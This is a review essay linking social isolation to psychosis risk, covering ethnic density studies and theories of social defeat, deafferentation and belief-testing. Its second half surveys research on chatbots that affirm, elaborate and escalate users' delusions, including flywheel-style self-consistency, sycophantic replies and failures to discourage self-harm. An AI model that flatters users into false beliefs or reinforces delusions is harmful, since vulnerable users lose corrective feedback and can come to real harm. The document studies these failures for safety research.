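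In the east of England, psychosis was more closely related to being a visible minority than to having moved country. *Ethnic Minority Status, Age-at-Immigration and Psychosis Risk in Rural Environments* (Kirkbride, Hameed and colleagues, 2017) covers 687 first episodes of psychosis among people aged 16 to 35 in the region. Compared with the white British population, incidence was 4.63 times as high among black Caribbean people (2.38 to 8.98, based on only ten patients), 4.06 times as high among black African people (2.63 to 6.25) and 2.31 times as high among people of Pakistani origin (1.35 to 3.94). White people from other countries had no extra risk (1.00, 0.77 to 1.32), while minorities born in the UK were also at higher risk. The pattern was similar in towns and in the countryside.

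Racism is an obvious possible cause, but few studies have measured it. *Traumatic Events, Social Adversity and Discrimination as Risk Factors for Psychosis* (Varchmin, Montag and colleagues, 2021) combined earlier meta-analyses and reports an odds ratio of 3.90 (3.25 to 4.70) for "vulnerability for racist discrimination", higher than its estimates for childhood adversity (2.81) and migration (2.22). However, it used black skin as a proxy for exposure to racism, so the 3.90 reflects how much more often Black people in these studies had psychosis, without showing how much of the excess racism caused. Genes are an unlikely explanation, because rates are not raised in the migrants' countries of origin. *The ethnic density effect in psychosis* (Baker, Jackson and colleagues, 2021) adds that biased diagnosis does not account for the excess either.

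### The ethnic density effect

Members of a minority tend to have a higher risk of psychosis where fewer of their neighbours share their background. Epidemiologists call this the ethnic density effect. To measure it, they compare members of the same minority who live in neighbourhoods where that minority makes up a small or large share of residents. Because everyone compared belongs to the same group, the group's higher overall risk cannot explain the difference. Poverty is also an unlikely explanation because, as Baker and colleagues point out, areas with many minority residents are often poorer, which should raise the risk there.

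Schofield, Thygesen and colleagues (2017), in *Ethnic density, urbanicity and psychosis risk for migrant groups*, measured the effect in Denmark, whose national registers record where people live and whether they receive psychiatric care. They followed 2.2 million people from their 15th birthday until 2013 at the latest. They divided migrants and the children of migrants into fifths according to how many residents of their parish came from the same part of the world. Among people of African origin, the lowest fifth lived in parishes where under 0.4% of residents had African origins, and the highest fifth in parishes where 3.7% to 18.5% did.

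The lowest fifth had 1.94 times the incidence of the highest (1.17 to 3.23). The ratio was 1.99 for people from Europe outside Scandinavia, 1.68 for those from the Middle East and 1.63 for those from Asia. These estimates account for parents' income and psychiatric history and for how urban the parish was. The researchers used each person's neighbourhood at age 15, when most people still live with their parents and have not fallen ill, so few people can have been living there because of early symptoms.

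Ethnic density can also hide the effect of city living on psychosis risk. Among migrants in Denmark, the risk did not appear to rise with population density until Schofield and colleagues adjusted for ethnic density. After that adjustment, it rose with population density for migrants of European and Middle Eastern origin, as it did for native Danes. Cities may raise migrants' risk while giving them more neighbours of their own background, which lowers it.

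A second analysis, *Neighbourhood ethnic density and psychosis* (Schofield, Thygesen and colleagues, 2018), separated people who moved to Denmark before they were 15 from people born there to two migrant parents. The table gives the incidence in the lowest fifth of ethnic density relative to the highest, with 95% intervals.

| Region of origin | Born abroad | Born in Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 1.39 (0.75 to 2.57) | 3.87 (1.77 to 8.48) |
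| Middle East | 1.01 (0.72 to 1.42) | 2.43 (1.18 to 5.00) |
| Europe outside Scandinavia | 1.69 (1.19 to 2.40) | 1.80 (1.27 to 2.56) |

The figure of 3.87 is imprecise because it compares only 11 cases with 15. But the trend across all five groups was also steeper for people of African or Middle Eastern origin born in Denmark than for those born abroad. Generation therefore moderates the density effect for both origins. For people of African origin, it does so in absolute rates as well as in ratios. Before adjustment, the lowest and highest fifths differed by about 34 cases per 10,000 a year among those born in Denmark and by about 5 among those born abroad.

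Schofield and colleagues suggest that the first generation's risk comes more from migration itself and earlier trauma, while the second generation's comes more from its position in Danish society. In the parishes with the most neighbours of the same background, they no longer detected a higher risk in the second generation than in native Danes. For people of Middle Eastern origin, the risk was lower (0.58, 0.37 to 0.91). This pattern does not necessarily hold in other countries. Baker and colleagues report a stronger density effect among first-generation African migrants in a Swedish cohort.

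Baker and colleagues pooled ten studies and found that a fall of 10 percentage points in the share of local residents from a person's own group was associated with 1.20 times the odds of psychosis (1.09 to 1.32). Results varied widely between groups. The association was strongest for Black people (1.71, 1.43 to 2.03), while none of the studies of Pakistani people in the UK found one. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that using a common unit of 10 points requires some extrapolation. Most Danes of African origin live in parishes where their group makes up less than 4% of residents, so a fall of 10 points is impossible there.

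The combined estimates that Varchmin and colleagues cite look much larger, at 4.51 for low ethnic density (2.25 to 8.58) and 2.52 for high density (1.28 to 5.32). These figures compare minorities with the majority, so they include minorities' higher overall risk. Dividing the low-density estimate by the high-density one gives about 1.8, close to the Danish results.

Something similar may happen to single people. In a Dutch study, Jim van Os and colleagues (2000) reported that single people had a higher incidence of schizophrenia if they lived in neighbourhoods with few other single people. Sheaves, Johns and colleagues (2020), in *The challenges and opportunities of social connection*, attribute this to greater isolation. For example, a single man living among couples and young families may have nobody to go out with on a Saturday night.

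Later research gives this idea little support. Baker and colleagues report that a British study found a difference in the same direction that could easily be due to chance. Their pooled estimate for groups defined by something other than ethnicity or migration was 1.02 (0.86 to 1.20). *Lack of fit with the neighbourhood social environment*, a national cohort study, found no such effect among people whose parents were socially disadvantaged. Being different from the neighbours may therefore matter mainly when the difference is ethnic, although researchers have tested few other kinds.

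### Limits of neighbourhood data

The Danish registers show how many of a teenager's neighbours shared their background, but not whether the teenager knew any of them. A girl of Somali descent in a nearly all-white parish may spend every weekend with cousins across the city, while another who lives among hundreds of Somali families may have no friends. Low ethnic density therefore cannot show that the people who fell ill were isolated.

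Comparing areas can also give the wrong direction for an individual risk. In the EU-GEI study, the incidence of psychosis was 1.68 times as high for every 10-point increase in the share of single-person households (1.24 to 2.27). This result and the Dutch finding that single people do better among other single people could both be true. Suppose that 10% of people in one town are single, and that psychosis develops each year in 50 per 100,000 of them and 10 per 100,000 of everyone else. The town's overall rate is 14 per 100,000. In a second town, half the people are single, and the rates are 30 for single people and 10 for everyone else. The second town's overall rate is 20, which is higher than the first town's even though its single people are at lower risk.

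The EU-GEI association also fell to 1.06 (0.78 to 1.43) when Jongsma and colleagues adjusted for home ownership. They measured both variables for regions larger than the areas where they counted cases, which makes the comparison even less precise. Results can change with the boundaries researchers choose, and Baker and colleagues found some evidence of stronger density effects in smaller neighbourhoods.

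Where people live also depends on their preferences, rents, jobs and relatives. Families that settle far from others of their background may differ from families that do not, in ways that could affect their children's risk. Experiments avoid this problem. Baker and colleagues describe two in which participants entered a virtual environment and researchers varied the ethnicity of the people in it. In one, people with psychosis showed a stronger bodily stress response than controls when few of the virtual people shared their ethnicity. The other found no effect on distress or paranoid thoughts. But spending a few minutes among virtual strangers is very different from growing up in a particular neighbourhood.

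### Social defeat

The best-known explanation for these patterns is social defeat. Selten and Cantor-Graae (2005) proposed that a long-term experience of defeat, meaning a subordinate position or outsider status, raises the risk of schizophrenia. They suggested that it acts through dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. Repeated defeat may make part of the dopamine system more active or reactive. Many researchers think excess dopamine activity makes unimportant events seem significant, so that a stranger's cough on a bus feels like a signal. A delusion may then develop as an explanation for the feeling.

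In *Low status, humiliation, dopamine and risk of schizophrenia*, Selten and Ormel (2023) redefine defeat as low status, often made worse by repeated humiliation. Status is the respect and deference people voluntarily give someone they consider valuable. It can fall while income rises, as it does for many people who move from Africa or the Caribbean to Europe. Selten and Ormel add a third factor, poor regulation of the dopamine system, to explain why most people with low status never develop schizophrenia.

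The main argument for the theory is the range of groups at higher risk. Psychosis is also more common among African-Americans, Aboriginal Australians and Māori, none of whom are recent migrants, and among people with hearing loss, a low IQ or a non-heterosexual orientation. Selten and Ormel argue that these groups are very unlikely to share a disorder of brain development but are all exposed to exclusion. The theory also has some experimental support. In one randomised trial they cite, negative feedback and social exclusion increased paranoid thoughts in people without a psychotic disorder, and lower self-esteem mediated the effect.

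The evidence on dopamine is less convincing. When researchers moved individually housed monkeys into groups, the availability of certain dopamine receptors rose in the monkeys that became dominant but not in the subordinate ones. In healthy people, a small study found a correlation of 0.71 between socioeconomic status and the availability of the same receptors, and a larger one found 0.35 in one of the brain regions it examined. But income and education are only rough measures of status, and studies of people without psychosis who have been exposed to defeat have had mixed results. *The Social Defeat Hypothesis of Schizophrenia* (2013), an earlier update of the theory, described the evidence as strong in animals and insufficient in humans.

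Critics also complain that defeat is hard to define. *The social defeat hypothesis of schizophrenia* (Schalbroeck, 2023) argues that problems of definition and measurement limit the theory's value as a scientific explanation. A reply, *The social defeat hypothesis of schizophrenia is more topical than ever* (Selten, 2023), says that the theory concerns unwanted outsider positions, which excludes expatriates and avant-garde artists. This narrows the definition, but the theory is still difficult to disprove if researchers can count anything from deafness to a low IQ as defeat after learning that it raises the risk of schizophrenia.

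Direct measurements of social defeat are rare. *Social Defeat, Psychotic Symptoms, and Crime in Young Caribbean Immigrants to Rotterdam* describes a survey of 18- to 24-year-olds about discrimination, their sense of control, and how they saw themselves and others. Women with higher defeat scores had more psychotic symptoms, mostly because of their negative views of themselves. The researchers conclude that social defeat theory may hold for only one gender. Because participants answered only once, the symptoms may also have lowered the women's opinion of themselves.

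### Social deafferentation

The psychiatrist Ralph Hoffman proposed a different explanation in 2007, based on deafferentation (the loss of incoming nerve signals). After an amputation, many people still feel the missing limb, and people who lose their sight sometimes see things that are not there, apparently because the brain produces its own sensations when the usual input stops. Hoffman suggested that when a vulnerable person withdraws from company, the parts of the brain that interpret other people may similarly begin to produce social meaning on their own, such as a voice that comments on what the person is doing.

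The theory would explain why hallucinations in psychosis so often take the form of people talking. It also fits some of the accounts that Sheaves and colleagues collected from 15 patients who had heard threatening or insulting voices. Of the 13 who could say what happened during conversation, nine reported that the voices were absent, less frequent or further in the background. One man said he had become increasingly isolated before he first heard voices.

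But almost all the participants also described withdrawing because of the voices, and a few found that company made the voices worse. Conversation may help by occupying a person's attention rather than by supplying missing social input. Evidence on the onset of psychosis is not especially favourable to the missing-input theory either. If the brain simply needs social input, visits from friends and family should matter a great deal, but Andreu-Bernabeu and colleagues found no clear genetic evidence that they do.

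Deafferentation also does not obviously explain the ethnic density effect, because a teenager in a parish with few African families may still talk to Danish classmates all day. Someone there who does not speak the language well could have very little conversation, and Baker and colleagues suggest that deafferentation may be a more common route to psychosis for migrants who face such barriers. If so, the risk associated with low ethnic density should be greatest in the first generation. The Swedish results for African migrants fit this prediction, but the Danish results do not.

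### Testing beliefs with other people

In the early 2000s, Philippa Garety, Daniel Freeman and their colleagues developed cognitive models of psychosis in which other people play a more specific role. A delusion starts with a puzzling experience, such as a feeling that people on the street are staring. Someone who is anxious or tends to jump to conclusions may explain it as a plot. Many people have thoughts like this and drop them, often after a friend offers a more ordinary explanation. Someone who has no friends to ask, or is afraid to mention the thought, is more likely to keep believing it.

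This could help explain the ethnic density effect, although the link is an inference. A Black woman who thinks a shop assistant is following her may be right, and Black neighbours who use the same shop could tell her whether it happens to them too. White neighbours might dismiss the idea because it has never happened to them, which wouldn't help her find out whether she was right.

Sheaves, Freeman and colleagues asked participants whether they had ever tested what the voices said by discussing it with someone. Four had done so successfully, two had tried without success and eight had never tried. Participants found this hard because they feared that they would upset their families, that friends would think them mad, or that the voices would punish them for talking. One man asked his parents to listen for the voices with him, and was frustrated when they told him within seconds that they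 could hear nothing. Another found it useful to check with friends but worried that they would feel he did not trust them.

The study shows that some people use others to test what they hear, but 15 interviews cannot show that lacking such tests causes psychosis. Other results are consistent with this explanation but don't settle the question. Sheaves and colleagues cite a study in which psychotic experiences were half as likely to persist in married people as in single people, but a spouse provides much more than a second opinion. The apparent benefit of a confidant in the genetic study fits the belief-testing account better than it fits deafferentation, because a person can have many visitors and tell none of them about a frightening idea.

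However, confiding a suspicion to someone helps only if they offer a useful reason to doubt it. Relatives may instead argue, refuse to listen or share the suspicion. In these models, the quality of the response therefore matters more than how much company a person has.

### What the theories imply for chatbots

All three theories are older than today's chatbots, so their implications for a friendly, agreeable one are inferences and have yet to be tested.

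If social defeat is the main problem, a chatbot might help a little. Selten and Ormel distinguish status from affection and from approval for doing the right thing, and note that people who cannot get enough of one may seek more of another. A chatbot can supply warmth and approval at any time. Selten and Ormel also cite research in which paranoia rose immediately after self-esteem dropped, so a kind conversation after a humiliating day at work might prevent some suspicious thoughts. In the interaction model, b3 for delusions would then be negative.

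However, a chatbot that is friendly to everybody cannot give much status, because status depends on respect that other people are free to withhold. Its approval does not stop a landlord from discriminating or make colleagues more respectful. If a person's actual standing is what matters, b3 would be close to zero. Its praise could even backfire if it convinces someone he has made a great discovery and the experts he writes to laugh at him.

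Under the deafferentation theory, a chatbot's effect depends on what the brain treats as social input. A chatbot takes turns, remembers details and answers personal questions, and some can speak aloud, but it offers no face-to-face contact or touch and has no life of its own. If conversation is enough, chatbots should protect people who otherwise speak to nobody, and voice may work better than text. If the brain needs the presence of another person, a chatbot would not help and could do harm by making it easier to stay at home. The theory is mainly about hallucinations, however, and most reported cases of chatbot-associated delusions involve few of them.

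The belief-testing account gives the most worrying prediction, that b3 for delusions would be positive. A friend can doubt a story about hostile neighbours because she has met them. A chatbot usually has only the user's version of events, and an agreeable one is unlikely to object. Someone who has already confided in it may no longer feel the need to ask a friend, and so may not get a second opinion. An isolated user may have nobody else to raise doubts.

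Chatbots might also help people who face the barriers that Sheaves and colleagues describe. One participant waited six months before telling her parents about the voices, and another had told no friend or relative in 15 years. People like them might tell a chatbot much sooner, since it cannot be hurt or gossip to the neighbours. A chatbot that asked careful questions and encouraged them to see a doctor could provide some of the correction they lacked. The prediction of harm therefore depends on the chatbot being agreeable.

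The explanations also differ in timescale. Social defeat builds up over years, and in Denmark the neighbourhood where people lived at 15 predicted illness well into adulthood. A few months with a chatbot should do little to undo that. But losing the people who would correct a frightening idea could matter within days if one appears while the user has nobody else to ask.

Each theory also implies a different moderator. Researchers would need to measure status and humiliation for social defeat, and the amount of human contact for deafferentation. The Lubben scale gives some idea of contact but almost none of status. A better question for belief-testing would be whether the user knows anyone who would tell them if they seemed wrong.

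## How an agreeable chatbot can strengthen a false belief

A person who confides a suspicion to an agreeable chatbot may come away more convinced of it, bring it up again and receive even stronger agreement. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, call this process bidirectional belief amplification. Folie à deux is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. They accept that much of their proposal is speculative. Researchers have tested some steps far better than others, and there is least evidence for the step that matters most for isolation, in which the user loses contact with people who would disagree.

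### The feedback loop

Suppose an office worker finds out that her team went to lunch without her and asks a chatbot whether they left her out on purpose. The chatbot has only her account, and its training favours agreement, so it replies that the exclusion does sound deliberate. It may also add a new idea, such as a reason her colleagues might feel threatened by her. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a much more extreme case of this kind of elaboration, in which the chatbot reframed a man's symptoms as part of a spiritual awakening, an idea that made up much of his delusional system.

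The worker now has what looks like a second opinion. Chatbots write fluently and confidently whether or not they are right, and people tend to give extra weight to anything that fits their beliefs. She comes back the next day with a stronger claim, that the team wants to force her out.

Each time she writes, the software gives the model the whole conversation so far, sometimes with notes saved from earlier ones. The model adapts its reply to that text, which by then contains both her suspicion and the model's agreement. If a reply does cast doubt on the suspicion, she can probably argue the doubt away, because chatbots tend to change their answers too readily when a user challenges them.

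Finally, she may spend less time with people who would disagree with her. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, suggest that some users come to prefer a chatbot to friends and relatives because it feels human and rarely contradicts them. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"*, argue that lonely people who rely on a chatbot as their main relationship lose "corrective social feedback". In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), an early set of scripted model tests, the simulated user turns away from outside opinions in the third of four phases and treats the model as the only confidant. None of these works measures how often real users withdraw this way.

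Dohnány and colleagues think isolation makes the feedback loop more dangerous for three reasons. Isolated and lonely people use chatbots more often and for longer. They are also more likely to attribute human qualities to gadgets, which may make them trust a chatbot as they would a friend. And someone who sees few people has fewer chances to test a belief against another person's view.

Only some of this is moderation, because heavier use is a difference in exposure. Treating the chatbot as human could make each hour of use riskier, but the evidence for this is weak. In one study that Dohnány and colleagues cite, people's beliefs shifted more if they thought the chatbot was intelligent, and whether they thought it was conscious mattered less. The clearest reason to expect moderation is the belief-testing account, in which isolated people lack others to check a belief with.

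Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 conversations about the missed lunch to show that the loop could work. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played a user with some degree of paranoia, and another played the chatbot. A third copy rated every message for paranoia from 1 to 10. When either side's message was more paranoid, the other's reply tended to be more paranoid too, with coefficients of 0.37 from chatbot to user and 0.45 from user to chatbot. But the researchers had instructed the chatbot to adopt one of six characters, some of which reinforced paranoia, so they had built in part of the effect. The simulation also shows only how a language model imitates a suspicious person, while a real person might get bored, end the conversation or ask a colleague about the lunch.

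### Evidence from real conversations

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) looked for the loop in 390,447 messages from the chats of 19 people who had become delusional while using chatbots. Most participants came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them. Ten had mainly used GPT-4o and one GPT-5, while the model was unknown for the other eight. A language model labeled whether each message endorsed a delusion, defined as apparent belief in something impossible or highly implausible. It labeled 15% of the users' messages and 29% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing one.

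Mehta and colleagues tested whether users would have become just as delusional whatever the chatbot wrote. They fitted two statistical models that predict whether the next message will endorse a delusion. In the first, each side's messages can influence both sides. The second leaves out the chatbot's influence on the user. The first model fitted the data much better, so the chatbot's messages helped to predict whether the user's next message would endorse a delusion, even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages.

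The full model has four pathways. Each delusional message influences later messages, and this influence fades over the following turns. If another delusional message arrives before the first one's influence has faded, their influences add up. For each pathway, the table shows the strength coefficient, the number of turns for half the influence to fade, and the average accumulated influence at any point. Strength and average influence are on the log-odds scale, where 0.7 roughly doubles the odds of a delusional message and 1.1 triples them.

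| Pathway | Strength | Half-life in turns | Average influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot (mirroring) | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user (reinforcement) | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to own later messages (entrenchment) | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to own later messages (self-consistency) | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A delusional message from the user strongly affects the chatbot, but the effect fades almost at once. The chatbot's effect on the user is weaker at first but lasts longer, and after about two turns it is the stronger one. The chatbot's earlier messages have the strongest influence overall, and they act on its own later messages. For about a quarter of the chatbot's messages, this influence raised the odds of another delusional message more than sevenfold. Users' earlier messages had that large an effect on only 3% of their later ones.

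Mehta and colleagues therefore compare the chatbot to a flywheel, the heavy wheel that keeps an engine turning between bursts of power. The user supplies the bursts by introducing or escalating a belief, and the chatbot sustains the belief by staying consistent with what it has already written. Once the chatbot's influence on itself rose, it tended to stay high for 17 of the chatbot's messages, compared with four for the user's influence on the chatbot.

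Public discussion mostly blames sycophancy, but a model trained to agree less with users could still be inclined to repeat its own mistakes. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing whether a model can recover after it has endorsed a delusion. If they are right about the flywheel, starting a new conversation should also help, unless the chatbot's memory carries the old one over.

The study does not prove that the chatbots changed what people believed. Something outside the conversation, such as a week without sleep, could have made users both more delusional and more likely to ask questions that drew delusional replies. The labels are also imperfect, since a majority of three human raters disagreed with about a third of the program's "delusional" labels on user messages. Everyone in the sample had come to harm, so the results may not apply to the many people who tell a chatbot a strange idea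 and then forget about it.

Mehta and colleagues did not measure their participants' social contact, so they could not test whether the chatbot had more influence on isolated users. They found that the chatbot's influence on users varied less from person to person than users' influence on the chatbot. This might suggest that users were similarly susceptible, but 19 people are too few to be confident.

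### How models respond to delusional messages

The loop depends on how readily the chatbot goes along with a delusion. Researchers can test this without putting anyone at risk, most simply by sending a single message and rating the reply. Elaine Shen and colleagues did this in a *JAMA Psychiatry* study, summarised in Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026). They wrote 79 messages expressing psychotic symptoms, such as suspicion or grandiose ideas, and 79 neutral messages of similar length and wording. They sent all of them to GPT-5 Auto, GPT-4o and the free version of ChatGPT, and two clinicians rated the replies.

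On the free version, the odds of a worse rating were 43 times as high for psychotic messages as for neutral ones. With the newer GPT-5 Auto, they were still nine times as high. These ratios do not measure the share of replies that were inappropriate. The study also covers only the first exchange of a conversation, when the model has no history of agreement to build on.

Differences between models can take several turns to appear. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares GPT-4o and GPT-5 in longer conversations through the ordinary ChatGPT interface. The two models behaved similarly for the first few turns, then diverged sharply in the second half. Over whole conversations, GPT-5 scored about a third as high as GPT-4o for reinforcing delusions, about a sixth as high for escalating them, and about half as high for sycophancy.

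*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 589 excerpts from real conversations. The excerpts, each up to 20 messages long, came from the transcripts of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. After each user message, a model received the original text up to that point and generated the next reply. Another model, GPT-5.1, judged whether the reply showed any of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion, declaring love for the user or discouraging self-harm.

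The researchers tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Alibaba. Delusional behaviours appeared in 86% of the original replies, but the researchers had chosen excerpts that contained harmful behaviour, so comparing new models with that figure exaggerates their progress. GPT-4o is a fairer baseline, with a rate of 50% on the same excerpts. The rate was 16% for the newer GPT-5.4, but 64% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% for a version of xAI's Grok 4.20.

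Some newer or larger models did worse than older or smaller ones. GPT-4 Turbo had a lower rate of delusional behaviours (32%) than its successor, GPT-4o. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 encouraged a personal relationship about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (27% against 14%). Longer reasoning before a reply made no clear difference. A model that agrees less can still give unhelpful replies. Alibaba's small Qwen3.5-9B was the least sycophantic model, but it discouraged violence or self-harm in only 5% of the relevant replies, compared with 63% for GPT-5.4.

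Moore and colleagues also added earlier messages from the same conversations to see how history affects replies. Each extra 100 messages raised the chatbot's rate of delusional behaviours by about 4 percentage points, even after they accounted for how often it had already behaved that way. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot failed to discourage self-harm 30% of the time, rising to 41% with 350 extra messages. A model that passes a short test may therefore be less safe for someone who has talked to it for weeks. In the experiments behind *AI Psychosis* (2026), however, adjusting the replies to a running score of the user's delusional language weakened the escalation considerably.

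Replaying old conversations makes the new model continue from another model's mistakes. GPT-5.4 might never have let a conversation reach that point. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by starting from the beginning with each of 15 models. Each model received one scripted message a day for 30 days, from a user who moved gradually from worries about online privacy to psychotic ideas. Four psychology students rated when each model began to treat the messages as a possible mental health problem.

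Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 did so within six days and repeatedly advised the user to step back from the chatbot. Two versions of GPT-5.1 took 7 and 14 days and never gave that advice. Six models, including GPT-4o and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, took at least three weeks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4 never did so. As in *DelusionEval*, newer models generally did better, but not always.

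An early warning may not be the safest reply. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended professional help and a break from the chatbot on the third day, when the user had reported only poor sleep and a feeling that his devices were watching him. Sterna and colleagues count this as a possible harm, because someone with mild and perhaps passing symptoms may need reassurance and help examining the idea. If a person has nobody else to talk to, ending the discussion may also remove their only chance to hear a reasonable objection to it.

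Sterna and colleagues wrote the user as isolated throughout. On the sixth day he mentions feeling more isolated, and between the eleventh and thirteenth he begins to wonder whether algorithms have influenced his friends, coworkers and family. This is a plausible account of how a delusion can lead someone to distrust the people who might correct it. But the study had no version in which he had close friends, so it cannot show whether the models treat isolated users differently. His messages also stayed the same whatever the models replied, so the replies could not make him better or worse.

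Changing a few lines of the script would show whether a model is more agreeable with a user who says he has nobody to talk to. But tests of models alone cannot establish whether the same reply has more effect on an isolated person.

### How much repeated agreement should count

Probability theory gives a way to calculate how much agreement should change a belief. Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing it if the belief is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the belief is false. Evidence supports the belief if this ratio is above 1 and counts against it if the ratio is below 1.

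Suppose the office worker starts with odds of 1 to 99 that her colleagues are plotting against her. She assumes that a chatbot would agree 65% of the time if the plot were real and 50% of the time if it were not. Each affirmation has a likelihood ratio of 0.65 / 0.50 = 1.3, which is weak evidence. But 20 affirmations multiply her odds by 1.3²⁰, or about 190, which raises them to 190 to 99, a probability of about 66%.

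Suppose that five people she knows tell her they see no sign of a plot, and she gives each opinion a ratio of 0.5. Together, the five opinions divide the odds by 32, which lowers the probability to about 6%. The order does not matter, and the table gives her final belief for each combination.

| Invented example | No chatbot | Twenty affirmations |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody disagrees | 1% | 66% |
| Five people disagree | 0.03% | 6% |

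The chatbot multiplies the odds by 190 in both rows, so disagreement from other people doesn't moderate its effect on a ratio scale. It does moderate the effect in percentage points, because the chatbot adds about 65 points to the person's belief when no one disagrees and about 6 points when five people do. The difference matters if people tend to act once they think a belief is more likely true than false. The worker might resign or confront her manager at 66%, but she would probably let it go at 6%.

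Her mistake is using a ratio of 1.3. If the chatbot agrees with whatever she suggests, it would have agreed just as often if there were no plot, so the correct ratio is 1. Her belief should stay at 1% however many times it agrees. Even with a less agreeable chatbot, she should not multiply the ratios as if 20 different people had replied, because each reply depends on the ones before it.

Disagreement lowers the worker's belief in the example, but Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting a delusion is often ineffective. If the worker thinks her friends are part of the plot, she may treat their denials as further evidence for it. With a ratio of 1.1 for each of the five people's denials, her belief would rise from 66% to about 76%. Contact with other people protects her only while she still trusts them, so it should help more when a suspicion is new than when it has become a firm delusion.

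Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, tested whether perfect reasoning would protect people. They simulated users who start at 50% on a question such as whether vaccines are safe and update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. In each of 100 rounds, the user states an opinion and the chatbot replies with one piece of evidence. In an impartial reply, the chatbot reports one of two true facts at random, while in a sycophantic reply it reports whatever best supports the user's stated opinion, true or false. They counted how many users became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer.

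Users who assumed that the chatbot was impartial rarely ended up with a false belief when it was. Significantly more did when only 10% of its replies were sycophantic, and about half did when all of them were. A chatbot that could report only true facts was safer, but it still misled some users by choosing facts that fit their views.

Warning simulated users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it. When most replies were sycophantic, these users soon noticed and stopped learning from the chatbot. They were at higher risk when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, because the other replies were still informative and they couldn't tell which were which. A chatbot that flatters occasionally may therefore mislead a careful user more than one that agrees with everything. Real users may also fail to act on their doubts. Chandra and colleagues mention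 two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect their chatbots of flattery during a delusional episode but continued to spiral.

The simulated users talk only to the chatbot, so the model in effect describes complete isolation. Chandra and colleagues did not vary the degree of isolation or model users withdrawing from other people. Adding a friend who sometimes gives an independent opinion would show how much outside contact it takes to prevent a spiral, at least for people who reason perfectly.

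### Isolation in the case reports

If isolation is important to how chatbots strengthen false beliefs, it should appear in descriptions of people who became ill. The evidence from published cases is mixed, partly because many reports contain little about the patient's social life.

Pierre and colleagues describe a 26-year-old medical professional with a history of depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, but not psychosis. After a shift that left her 36 hours short of sleep, she asked GPT-4o to help her find a digital version of her brother, who had died three years earlier. The chatbot warned that it could not replace him, but also wrote that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she was not crazy. Within hours she was in a psychiatric hospital, convinced that she could communicate with him. She recovered with antipsychotic medication, then relapsed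 three months later, after her psychiatrist stopped it and she again slept badly.

The transcripts fit the affirmation and elaboration steps well, but the report does not say whom she lived with or how often she saw friends. Pierre and colleagues still cite her case, along with media accounts, to support the idea that immersion in a chatbot to the exclusion of people is a warning sign. The report documents her immersion well, but not whether it replaced contact with people. She also took a prescribed stimulant, described herself as prone to magical thinking and had her second episode with little encouragement from the chatbot.

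*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Klaus Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026) describes a high-functioning student in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness and no drug use. He started using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis and gradually began asking it deeply personal questions. Over eight weeks he became convinced that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently confirmed these beliefs, and he wrote to several politicians about them. Seven months after leaving hospital, he had no symptoms and was working full time.

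This case is the stronger evidence that severe delusions can develop without an obvious prior vulnerability. It provides no evidence for the isolation step, because the summary does not mention his friends, family contact or living situation. Being a student writing a thesis does not show that he was isolated, since he may have spent long days alone and still shared a flat and eaten with friends every evening.

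He had mania, and the medical professional may have had it too, which makes the role of false beliefs less clear. *Chatbots and delusions* proposes that chatbots contribute to mania mainly in other ways, such as reinforcing an elated mood, keeping pace with racing thoughts and reducing users' sleep. Isolation could still matter, because someone who lives alone has nobody to notice that they have stopped going to bed. That mechanism would be different from having nobody to question a belief.

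*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes the case in which isolation is clearest. A 19-year-old man with a history of social anxiety came to a first-episode psychosis programme already withdrawn and convinced that online media contained coded messages for him. After six weeks of treatment he had improved little, and he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. The withdrawal and the delusion came before his heavy chatbot use, so the chatbot more likely hindered his recovery than caused his illness. His withdrawal may also have been an early symptom, as it often is before a first episode.

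Other patients had people close to them. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* describes a married 30-year-old software developer who developed paranoid delusions. She had had a successful career and no earlier psychiatric problems, but she was somewhat socially anxious and tended to withdraw when relationships became difficult. In Aquilina's *Digital Echo Chambers* (2026), parents brought a 13-year-old girl to hospital with insomnia, confusion and delusions. After taking away her phone, they found thousands of messages she had sent to a chatbot over three months, along with replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. She also had a mild fever and a cold, so physical illness may have contributed.

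Neither of them was alone in the usual sense, but other people can correct a belief only if they know about it. The girl's parents did not discover the conversations until she was already ill. This suggests that asking whom a person confides in is more useful than counting how many people they see, which is also what the belief-testing account of psychosis suggests.

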